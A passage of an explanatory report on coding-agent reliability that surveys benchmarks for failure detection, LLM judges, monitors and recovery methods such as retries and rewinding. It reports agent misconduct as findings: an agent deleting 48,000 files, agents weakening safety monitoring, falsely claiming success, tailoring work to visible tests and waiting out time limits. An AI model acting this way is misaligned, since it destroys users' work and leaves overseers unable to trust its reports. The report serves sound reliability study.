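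In September, a developer had an agent rebuild a test environment that contained links to live folders. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 working files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion took 103 seconds. The accident also destroyed the project's version history, which could have been used to restore the files but was stored on the same machine with no remote copy.

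In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

News stories can't show how common such damage is, because nobody counts the runs where nothing went wrong. Benchmarks give a rough idea for code. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on finding and fixing bugs in interactive software. The best agent fixed the target bug in 59% of tasks, and every agent left the working features intact in at least 97.5%. Results were much worse on the software-editing tasks in *AgentSWE*. In 14 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the edited product allowed a change it should have blocked, such as repeating an operation meant to run only once. Many of those tasks involved crash recovery and permissions, so the agents were working directly on the product's safeguards. Migrating a test file is closer to ordinary bug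 fixing, unless the agent edits the shared setup.

### What better models have fixed

Basic mistakes with tools and plans have become rarer. Nova 1 Pro completed 4% of the tasks set by Ritchie and colleagues, and its successor, Nova 2 Pro, completed 27%. Gemini's score rose from 19% with 2.5 Pro to 40% with 3 Pro. Stronger models were also more likely to try something else after an unexpected result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the graphics cards.

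Failures of common sense have been harder to fix. GPT-5 completed 57% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 61%. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a message from a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but failed to include it.

Models released in 2026 still run out of time, overfit to visible examples and claim to have finished when they haven't. ShellBench tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and omissions still caused about half of the failures there. *DuMateBench* and *AgentSWE* did not test the newest models.

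Training may explain part of this pattern. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests that developers already train models for calibration and safety, which have improved, but not yet for consistency or for predicting failures, which have not improved. If so, some of the persistent failures may end once developers start working on them.

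Part of the pattern may also be an illusion, because an early failure hides any that would have come later. Suppose an old model fails 80 tasks out of 100, 60 through wrong tool use and 20 through poor common sense. A new model fails only 35, 5 through wrong tool use and 30 through poor common sense. The increase in common-sense failures doesn't show that common sense got worse, because tool errors ended most of the old model's runs before it needed any. To find out what has changed, researchers would have to count failures by category for old and new models on the same tasks, and Ritchie and colleagues plan to publish such counts. Until then, a team that upgrades its agent should expect some of the remaining failures to be unfamiliar, and shouldn't assume that checks designed for the old model will catch them.

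## How a failed run is detected

An agent can report success when it has failed, so a team needs a check, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a result. Examples are a test suite and a second model that reads the work.

### How many wrong results get through

A check can reject a correct result, which wastes the time of whoever looks into it, or accept a wrong one, which leaves the team with a silent failure.

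Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and a check accepts 95% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones. Everything it rejects goes to a person. The outcome depends heavily on how good the agent is:

| | 80 runs correct | 40 runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 76 | 38 |
| Wrong results accepted | 4 | 12 |
| Correct results sent to a person | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong results sent to a person | 16 | 48 |
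| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 5% | 24% |

With the better agent, the check accepts 80 results, 4 of which are wrong, and sends 20 to a person, 4 of which are correct. With the worse agent, the same check accepts 50 results, 12 of which are wrong. A team that tests a check on easy files and then uses it on hard ones could get nearly five times the rate of silent failures it expected.

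If p is the share of runs that are correct, a the share of correct results the check accepts, and b the share of wrong results it accepts, then:

share of accepted results that are wrong = b(1 − p) / (ap + b(1 − p))

Lowering b reduces the wrong share much more than raising a does. With the worse agent, cutting b from 20% to 5% reduces the wrong share from 24% to 7%, while raising a from 95% to 100% reduces it only to 23%. Adding a second check with the same error rates would reduce it from 24% to about 6%, but only if the two checks err independently. A second test suite adds little if it ignores the same part of the code as the first.

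Teams rarely know b. They can estimate it by inspecting a sample of accepted results, but small samples are unreliable. If 4 of 80 accepted results are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 31% chance of containing none of them. Planting known faults gives an estimate faster, but only for the kinds of fault planted.

### Proofs and tests

There are six common kinds of check, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

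| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Any step that doesn't follow from the stated rules | A specification that isn't what people meant | Writing the specification and proof in a formal language |
| Executable tests | Wrong behaviour on the inputs tested | Wrong behaviour on other inputs | Writing tests and running them |
| Comparison with a known state | Any difference from the expected data or output | Rules broken along the way, and damage elsewhere | Someone needs the right answer in advance |
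| Static analysis | Errors visible in the code without running it, such as mismatched types | Valid code that does the wrong thing | A few seconds of computing, plus false alarms |
| Model as judge | Problems visible in whatever the model reads | Plausible mistakes | A model call for each result |
| Agent's own report | Problems the agent noticed | Problems it didn't notice | Almost nothing |

The order is only approximate, since an exact comparison with a known answer is better than a poor test suite.

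A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies every step of a formal proof, but it doesn't check whether the statement being proved captures what was intended. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Few teams have formal specifications for everyday code, so most rely on tests.

Tests can miss a fault even when a project's own developers wrote them. The benchmark *SWE-bench* uses real issues from open-source projects and requires an agent's patch (its change to the code) to pass the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a SWE-bench task from the web framework Django in which a complete fix had to change a function called escape() and also update code elsewhere that processes web addresses. The developers' test checked only the output of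 escape(), so a patch that left the other code unchanged passed every test.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers who added tests to *SWE-bench* found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing. In an older benchmark, using 80 times as many tests reduced models' pass@k scores by up to 29%.

Adding tests can also cause the opposite error, rejecting a correct patch because it solves the problem differently from the official fix. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) discusses a project that used the official fixes to generate stronger tests for 500 *SWE-bench* tasks. The project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, and in 53 of them they had to repair tests that fitted the official fix too closely.

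Agents add a further difficulty, since they may fit their work to any tests they can see, as happened in *AgentSWE*.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026) compared *SWE-bench* test results with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

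The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so their decisions were rather noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

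Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for not following the project's standards, which a team might not count as a failed run. They rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the issue. METR also tried a milder standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap was about the same, so objections to minor details can't explain all of it.

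The tests seldom rejected valid work, doing so on only one of the 27 issues covered by the 31 failing patches. In the worked example's terms, a is high and b is much too high, at least by the maintainers' standard.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. But an unattended run has no reviewer either, so the study's conditions match unattended use fairly well.

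### Known states and static analysis

*τ-bench* compares database states, which catches any wrong or missing record, whatever the agent reports, but doesn't show what steps the agent took. Advani cites a study in which agents broke a procedure in 27% to 78% of the *τ-bench* runs scored as successes, for example by skipping a required policy check. The range is uncertain because the study relied partly on model judges.

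Most new work has no known answer to compare with, but a migrated test file can be compared with the old version. Because a migrated test can pass without checking anything, a team can plant a bug in the code being tested, then run the old and new tests. If the old tests fail and the new ones pass, the migration has lost a check. Programmers call this mutation testing. It requires running both versions for every planted bug, which takes little time for one file but much more for 1,000.

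Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, can find a call that passes text to a function that takes a number, even in code that no test runs. For a migration, a simple script could flag every new file that has fewer assertions (lines that compare actual results with expected ones) than the file it replaces. Some of the flagged files would be fine, because two assertions can legitimately become one.

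Teams can use the same approach to look for danger in an agent's set-up before it runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic rules could find unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that were right. Flagging every permission as unnecessary scored 0.60, the rules 0.65, and a language model 0.70. On this evidence, a team would do better to grant an agent only the tools on a short written list than to grant many and scan for mistakes.

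### Models as judges

A model judge can assess things that tests don't cover, such as whether a name is misleading or a requirement has been forgotten. How well it does this depends partly on what it is given to read.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into each. Four types of fault changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A mid-sized model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It received the same text for the original, correct runs and flagged them just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

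When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Real failures are messier than one scripted fault, so a judge probably wouldn't score perfectly on ordinary work. The experiment still shows that a judge's detection rate can't be interpreted without its false alarm rate on comparable correct runs.

Reading the whole log doesn't always help. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to distinguish real successes from false claims of success in customer-service runs. The models were scored by AUROC, which, like the Princeton study's discrimination score, measures how well a judge separates good runs from bad ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the official task specification made no real difference. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, whether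 or not the work had been done.

A simple statistical classifier based on which words and phrases appeared in a run scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If people reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for the judge.

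One of Advani's comparisons is misleading, for the reason given in the worked example. At that 10% rate, 58% of the judge's flags were right, compared with 50% of the classifier's. But the published figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. With the same share of false successes as in the classifier's test, only about 11% of the judge's flags would have been right.

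The classifier did much worse on retail tasks when trained on airline tasks, and vice versa, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Retraining with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised the AUROC to around 0.8. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident tone changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases. Newer judges may do better than these five, particularly if they can query the database directly.

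*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested judges on agents operating phone apps, found no consistent advantage in using a judge from a different company than the agent's. GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted 23% of the failed runs by models from its own family and 9% of those by other models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed the opposite pattern, accepting 13% of its own family's failures and 32% of the others. Judges from other families also missed the failures of GPT agents more often, which accounts for most of GPT-5-mini's apparent bias. Typical mistakes were accepting a screen that merely looked like the right one, overlooking an unfinished part of the task, and missing a condition such as "cheapest".

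### Agents' confidence in their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from *SWE-bench Pro*, a harder benchmark whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, once before seeing any attempt and once after reading the finished patch. In a further test, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

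| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. They were also slightly worse at identifying failures after reading the patch than before it existed. The differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks, but they go in the same direction for every model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task.

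Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. One patch was meant to add a missing identifier to search results in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had the same effect. Bug hunting also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

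Averaged over the models, the ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, and the bug-hunting reviewers did so for 45%. If a team accepted every patch rated that high, b in the worked example would be 72% or 45% instead of 20%. The models' average success rate was 28%, so even if the team accepted every correct patch, about 65% of the accepted patches would be wrong with ordinary review and 54% with bug hunting.

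Using a reviewer model from another company didn't reliably solve the problem here either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found similar overconfidence on *ProgramBench*, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on hidden tests by an average of 20 percentage points. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Yet on one task, both estimated about 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

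An agent can also be wrong about its progress during a run. *ResearchGym* (2026) quotes an agent that logged "Pipeline is in strong state" during a machine learning experiment, when its average score was about 17 and the method it was supposed to improve on scored 3,395. The agent had made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without checking any results.

These findings fit the Princeton study, where calibration improved far more than discrimination did.

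### Watching a run in progress

All the checks so far can be done after the run ends. Some failures do less harm if they are caught earlier, such as when an agent is quickly using up its budget or is about to delete something.

A limit on time, money or steps is the simplest control. It has to be enforced from outside the agent, because agents are bad at keeping to a schedule. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a stated time on 222 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9. It ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. GPT-6 Astra typically missed by a factor of only 1.2. However, in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers examined, it seemed to have finished and then waited for the time to pass, so a long run does not prove that an agent worked thoroughly.

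Agents' forecasts of how long they will take are a poor basis for setting a time limit. On *ProgramBench*, GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. A team can instead set the limit slightly above the time that nearly all past successful runs took. This works well for migrating similar files, but badly where successful runs vary a lot in length, as they may have for Claude Opus 4.8, whose runs on *ProgramBench* lasted from 10 minutes to almost three hours.

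Loop detection can stop a stuck agent well before it reaches the limit. The harness records recent tool calls and intervenes if, say, the same command has produced the same error three times in a row. This takes almost no compute. However, a detector that looks for exact repeats can miss an agent that changes one character on each attempt, and a detector that accepts looser matches may interrupt legitimate repetition, such as reading the same log every few minutes to monitor a training run.

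Monitors look for less obvious problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explain that developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning, or both, so that they can block harmful actions before they take effect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a monitor may need to detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an agent's visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal for monitors.

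Predicting from the early steps that a run will fail is much harder than recognising a forbidden command. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of statistical monitors on 660 customer-service runs from *τ-bench*. None reached an AUROC of 0.70, even with the complete log.

Scores were higher on 376 coding runs, but the monitors would not do this well in live use. After a quarter of each run, a monitor that analysed how the steps depended on one another scored 0.74. A monitor that used only the size of the run so far did at least as well, at 0.79, because failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter. The first quarter of a short run is also short, so its size indicates how long the whole run will be, which nobody knows while the run is still going.

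Asking a model partway through a run to estimate its chance of success was no more useful. Kaddour and colleagues had reviewing agents do this when each coding run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Confidence fell over time in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Stopping every run in which confidence fell would have ended most of the successful runs along with the failed ones.

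### Finding the step that caused the failure

A team can reject a bad result without knowing what went wrong, but it usually has to find the mistake before it can fix the agent's instructions or tools. That may mean searching a long log.

The 2025 *Who&When* benchmark has 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together, and people marked the decisive mistake in each. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often a method names the exact step where that mistake occurred, and agent accuracy is how often the step it names belongs to the right agent. Early results were poor, with *AgenTracer* putting the accuracy of leading reasoning models at generally below 10%. It also reports that a small model trained for the task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%.

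General models have since improved a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on 126 of the *Who&When* runs, and the best, GPT-5.5, identified the decisive step in 45% of them. In separate tests, the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50%.

These logs are also fairly short. Random guesses were right 12% of the time, which suggests that a typical log has about eight steps. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, so its mistakes are probably harder to locate.

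Some of the misses may be due to the benchmark's design, because a run can fail from several mistakes and people may reasonably disagree about which was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that much of the poor performance comes from how researchers design such benchmarks, and asks models to explain each harmful step and propose a better action. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a more precise target, the first failure from which the agent could not recover. Its 170 failed runs include software development and incident handling in live systems, so it is closer to closed technical work than *Who&When*.

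*Who&When Pro* avoids disputes about the right answer by creating the failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error, a method that has produced 12,326 failed runs. Inserted errors can look out of place, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that give them away. On another collection, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The program did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, which are the ones a team would face.

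A method that is right half the time can still be useful when many runs fail for the same reason. If 30 migrated files fail and the model attributes 15 of the failures to the same line of the shared setup, that line is a good place for an engineer to start looking.

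## How a run recovers without a person

When a check rejects a migrated file, the harness can let the agent retry before an engineer has to look at the file. A retry usually takes few resources, but it helps only if it changes whatever caused the failure. If the agent misread its instructions, for example, sending the same command again won't help.

### Five ways to try again

If an agent's test command fails because the network dropped out, the harness can wait a few seconds and send the same command again, waiting longer after each failure. Retrying works for temporary faults, such as a timeout or an overloaded server, but not for a wrong command.

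If the command keeps failing, the agent can choose another tool or plan. It reads the error and looks for another way to get the same result, such as calling the test runner directly instead of through a broken script. This lets the run recover from a permanent fault in one tool, as long as an alternative exists and the agent has detected that something is wrong.

The harness can also restart the agent with a clean context by opening a new conversation with the original instructions and perhaps a short note on what failed. This helps when the agent is stuck on a wrong idea or its context window is full of old output. Files the agent damaged stay damaged unless the harness resets them too.

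The harness can return to a saved state only if it saves copies of the files and the conversation during the run. After a mistake, it restores both to a point just before the mistake, and the agent continues from there. This repairs the damage and keeps the earlier good work.

Finally, the harness can start an independent run with the original files and an agent that has no record of the failed attempt. This fixes failures that were partly bad luck, such as a poor choice of plan. It won't help if the instructions are wrong or the task is too hard for the agent.

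### When a retry does the job twice

Retrying a call can repeat an action that already succeeded. If an agent sends a payment service a request to charge a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the charge went through, and a retry may charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on 12 simulated business workflows, including payments, messages and database changes. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of trials when nothing failed. The researchers then dropped the service's reply after it had made the change. A harness that simply retried caused duplicates in 58% of all trials. It recovered in only 21% of the trials that the agent could otherwise complete, compared with 78%, and no duplicates, when the fault came before the change.

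The usual remedy is to make operations repeatable, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once, as with setting a price to $5 rather than adding $5 to it. For an operation like a payment, the harness can attach a unique key to the request, and the service ignores repeat requests with the same key. Only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported such keys, so adding keys raised recovery only to 33%. Once all the services supported them, recovery reached 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The models were the same throughout, so the weakness was more in the services than in the agents.

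If a service doesn't support keys, the harness can check whether the change was made before it tries again. On four of the workflows, this raised recovery after a lost reply from 43% to 75%. When a fault interrupted a change halfway, plain retries never succeeded, and checking first succeeded in only 26% of trials, with all the successes in one workflow. In another workflow, a leftover lock file kept Git, the version-control program, from running, and the harness had no permitted way to fix that.

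File migration is mostly safe to repeat. Writing the whole new version of a file again gives the same result, but appending a line to a shared list again duplicates the line.

### Finding another way

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether agents can find another solution when a tool breaks. The agents answered 830 questions about databases by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two separate solutions. The test software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned a message explicitly instructing it to try a different one.

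Accuracy fell sharply for all five models in the main test. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 71% to 41%, GPT-4o from 61% to 38%, and the three open models by 19 to 29 percentage points. In more than half of each model's failures, the agent's searches never found the right function. Qwen 2.5 lost only a little accuracy when it received only three functions, all relevant. When the researchers left only useless functions, Qwen generally kept trying them until it ran out of turns, while Llama 3.3 was more likely to give up.

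These models are now old, and the test measured how well they searched for a substitute tool as much as how well they recovered. In a closed workflow, the team can avoid much of that search by naming the substitute in advance.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models and also included faults that produce no error message. They built 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task ran once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. An explicit fault returns an error such as "404". An implicit fault returns an answer that looks normal but is wrong, such as a negative stock count. Either kind could be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

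The researchers also ran the faulty tasks with a longer prompt that warned the agent that tools might fail and outlined how to recover. The recovery rate in this table is the share of faults the agent handled properly, by retrying, switching tools, or stopping if the task had become impossible. The other columns show the share of whole tasks completed.

| Fault | Recovery rate, nine models, with warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without → with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without → with warning |
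|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | 81% | 49% → 76% | 60% → 65% |
| Explicit, permanent | 38% | 27% → 40% | 30% → 43% |
| Implicit, temporary | 28% | 6% → 28% | 7% → 43% |
| Implicit, permanent | 18% | 6% → 25% | 9% → 34% |

Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. When an implicit fault came without a warning, the agents failed nearly every task, even though calling the same tool again would have fixed the temporary faults. The agents mostly accepted what the tools returned. The same problem could occur in a migration if a test runner reported "0 failures" because it had found no tests.

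The warning clearly helped, but Zhu and colleagues gave it only on tasks that contained a fault, so they couldn't measure its drawbacks in ordinary use. There, an agent would get the warning on every task and might start to distrust good results or repeat calls that had worked.

Agents did best on tasks with a simple substitute for the broken tool, and worse on tasks with no substitute or with many interlocking routes. Across the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. With only six models from several companies, this trend is rough at best, but *Hell or High Water* also found that larger models were no more resilient.

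### Advice at the right moment

The warning included both a notice that tools might fail and advice on what to do about it. A message can also help just by making the agent stop and look again. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of the interruption.

The study used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and three GPT-5.6 models: Luna (the cheapest), Terra, and Sol (the most capable). In one task, an agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it responded, and stopped. The server shut down when the agent's session ended, so it was no longer running for the final test.

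Agarwal and Jain read through failures like this and wrote rules to prevent them. The harness first checks the task description for phrases that show whether a rule applies, such as one requiring a server to stay reachable. It then monitors the agent's actions for a state that preceded past failures. In this case, the agent tries to stop when it hasn't launched the server separately from its own session and tested it afterwards. The harness then adds an instruction to do both and gives the agent another turn. Two of the rules instead block a command, such as one that would open a damaged database before the agent has copied it. None of the rules contains the solution to a task.

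The main experiment ran Terra on the 14 tasks to which the rules applied, twice per task under each of five conditions. In one condition, the harness interrupted the agent at the same moments as the real rules but showed it a generic request to review its work. The last column shows how often the agent did what the relevant rule called for, excluding four attempts per condition that the software couldn't score.

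| Condition | Attempts passed, of 28 | Recommended behaviour, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11 | 11 |
| Real rules | 17 | 22 |
| Same moments, generic text | 10 | 13 |
| Always told to verify | 11 | 14 |
| Always told to reconsider | 12 | 12 |

Neither interruption alone nor general advice to be careful had a measurable effect. The specific instruction nearly always changed what the agent did, but only 12 of the 22 attempts with the recommended behaviour passed. In one task, the agent had to write a replacement for an existing program. It compared its version with the original, as the rule required, but couldn't get the two to match.

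The real rules beat the generic text by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 46, p = 0.061), which is promising but not conclusive. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the generic version never blocked a command. Agarwal and Jain had developed the rules on the same pool of tasks, so the result doesn't show that the rules would help on new ones. Agarwal and Jain are also cofounders of Failproof AI, which develops the software that ran the rules.

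They then ran all 87 usable tasks twice with rules and twice without, using a different set of rules for each model:

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both attempts, without → with rules | 51% → 54% | 55% → 61% | 64% → 74% |
| Passed at least one, without → with rules | 69% → 72% | 74% → 80% | 86% → 87% |
| Tasks passed exactly once, without → with rules | 16 → 16 | 16 → 17 | 19 → 12 |
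| Change in cost | −5% | +1% | +48% |

Agarwal and Jain conclude that rules mainly turn occasional successes into dependable ones. Sol's results fit this conclusion, as the number of tasks it passed exactly once fell from 19 to 12. For Luna and Terra that number hardly changed, because the rules also helped them solve tasks they had previously failed twice. The agents also did worse on some tasks. Terra improved on 21 tasks and did worse on 11, and these changes may be partly chance.

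While writing the rules, Agarwal and Jain tested 13 configurations for Terra before settling on one. They dropped several broad rules that had no effect or broke runs that were going well. They didn't record how many hours the work took.

### Running the task again

Without any rules, each model passed 16 to 19 of the 87 tasks in exactly one of two identical attempts. If a reliable check could identify failed runs, a second independent run would therefore fix a good number of them without any diagnosis.

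For Sol, rerunning the failures once would have been better value than the rules. A single attempt succeeded 75% of the time on average. One round of reruns would have raised that to 86% with about 25% more runs, while the rules raised it to only 80% and cost 48% more. For Terra, the rules raised success from 64% to 71% at almost no extra cost, while one round of reruns would have raised it to 74% with 36% more runs. A team with a good test suite should probably start with reruns. Rules have a clearer advantage when the team has no reliable way to tell which runs failed.

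Reruns don't help with every kind of task. *AOI* (2026) reports five independent rounds of tests on cloud-computing problems. The rate at which agents noticed that something was wrong varied between 53% and 75% across rounds, but the rate at which they fixed problems was 23.1% in all five. *AOI* interprets this as a sign that the failed repairs were beyond the agents' ability. That may well be right, but the agents could also have fixed the same number of problems each round without fixing the same ones.

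### Retrying against a flawed check

More attempts also give a flawed check more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of its attempts. The check rejects any one attempt with probability 0.95, and ten independent attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. So ten attempts produce a false success about 40% of the time, and twenty do so 64% of the time. In general, if the check wrongly accepts a share b of wrong results, then for a task the agent can't do:

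chance of a false success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − b)^k

A real batch includes some tasks the agent can't do. In the running example of 1,000 files, suppose the agent has an 80% chance of getting each of 900 files right on any attempt and can never get the other 100 right. The check accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work, and the harness reruns only the files the check rejects.

| Passes | Correct files accepted | Wrong files accepted | Files left over |
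|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 14 | 266 |
| 3 | 883 | 25 | 92 |
| 10 | 889 | 51 | 60 |

The second and third passes are well worth running. The next seven take about 525 runs and add 6 correct files and 26 wrong ones, because almost all the files left by then are impossible to do correctly. The count of finished files keeps rising, so the team might think the extra passes are working.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern on short programming problems. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests on the harder problems that remained. When the researchers penalized these false successes, only a limited number of attempts was worth making, however little compute each one took.

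The 40% figure assumes that the check's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, but often they aren't. A test suite might accept every wrong answer on 5% of the impossible tasks and none on the others. The false success rate is then 5% after both one attempt and ten. If the suite instead accepts 10% of wrong attempts on half of the tasks and none on the other half, ten attempts give a false success rate of 33%. For a given average error rate, the false success rate after repeated attempts is highest when the mistakes are independent.

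The error rate may rise with each attempt, though, because an agent that sees why the check rejected its work can adjust the work to suit the check, as the hard-coded database agent in *AgentSWE* did. If the chance of a wrong acceptance rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 5% on the first to 14% on the tenth, ten attempts give a false success 63% of the time.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) presents a method for dividing a computing budget between attempts and checks. The method accounts for mistakes that are correlated between repeated calls to one judge or between the models that produce the work.

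Rerunning an unreliable check on an unchanged result until it passes is especially risky. If a test passes a broken file 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that the file will pass at least once in five tries. A harness can reasonably rerun a check that never finished, for example because the test machine crashed, but not one that finished and rejected the result.

Checks can also reject good work, and the harness then keeps retrying a task the agent has already done. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one set of checks for rebuilt software. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. If every run in a batch of independent runs fails the same test, someone should check whether the test is wrong.

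### Going back to a saved state

After a mistake, an agent can start over and lose its correct work, or continue with the damage still in place. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared both options with returning to a saved state. Its software saves the files and the conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

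In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then produce a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately faulty ones. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

- When it pressed on, it tried to recreate the six files, but they didn't match the originals.
- When it started over from the original files with notes from earlier attempts, it lost the repaired library each time. It made 26 attempts and never met every requirement.
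- When it could rewind, it made the same mistake, returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, and used the right setting. It kept the repaired library and finished the task.

Across 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62% of the time when it continued from where it was and 88% when it could rewind to an earlier point. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and told the agent to try a different approach. It recovered 8% of the runs by continuing and 30% by rewinding.

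The software has to restore the files and the conversation together. When it restored the conversation but left the files as they were, success fell to 44%, well below the rate when the agent just continued, presumably because the conversation described files that had since changed. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 66%, and leaving out the note gave 51%. A harness that clears an agent's context without resetting its files, or at least describing their current state, may therefore do more harm than good.

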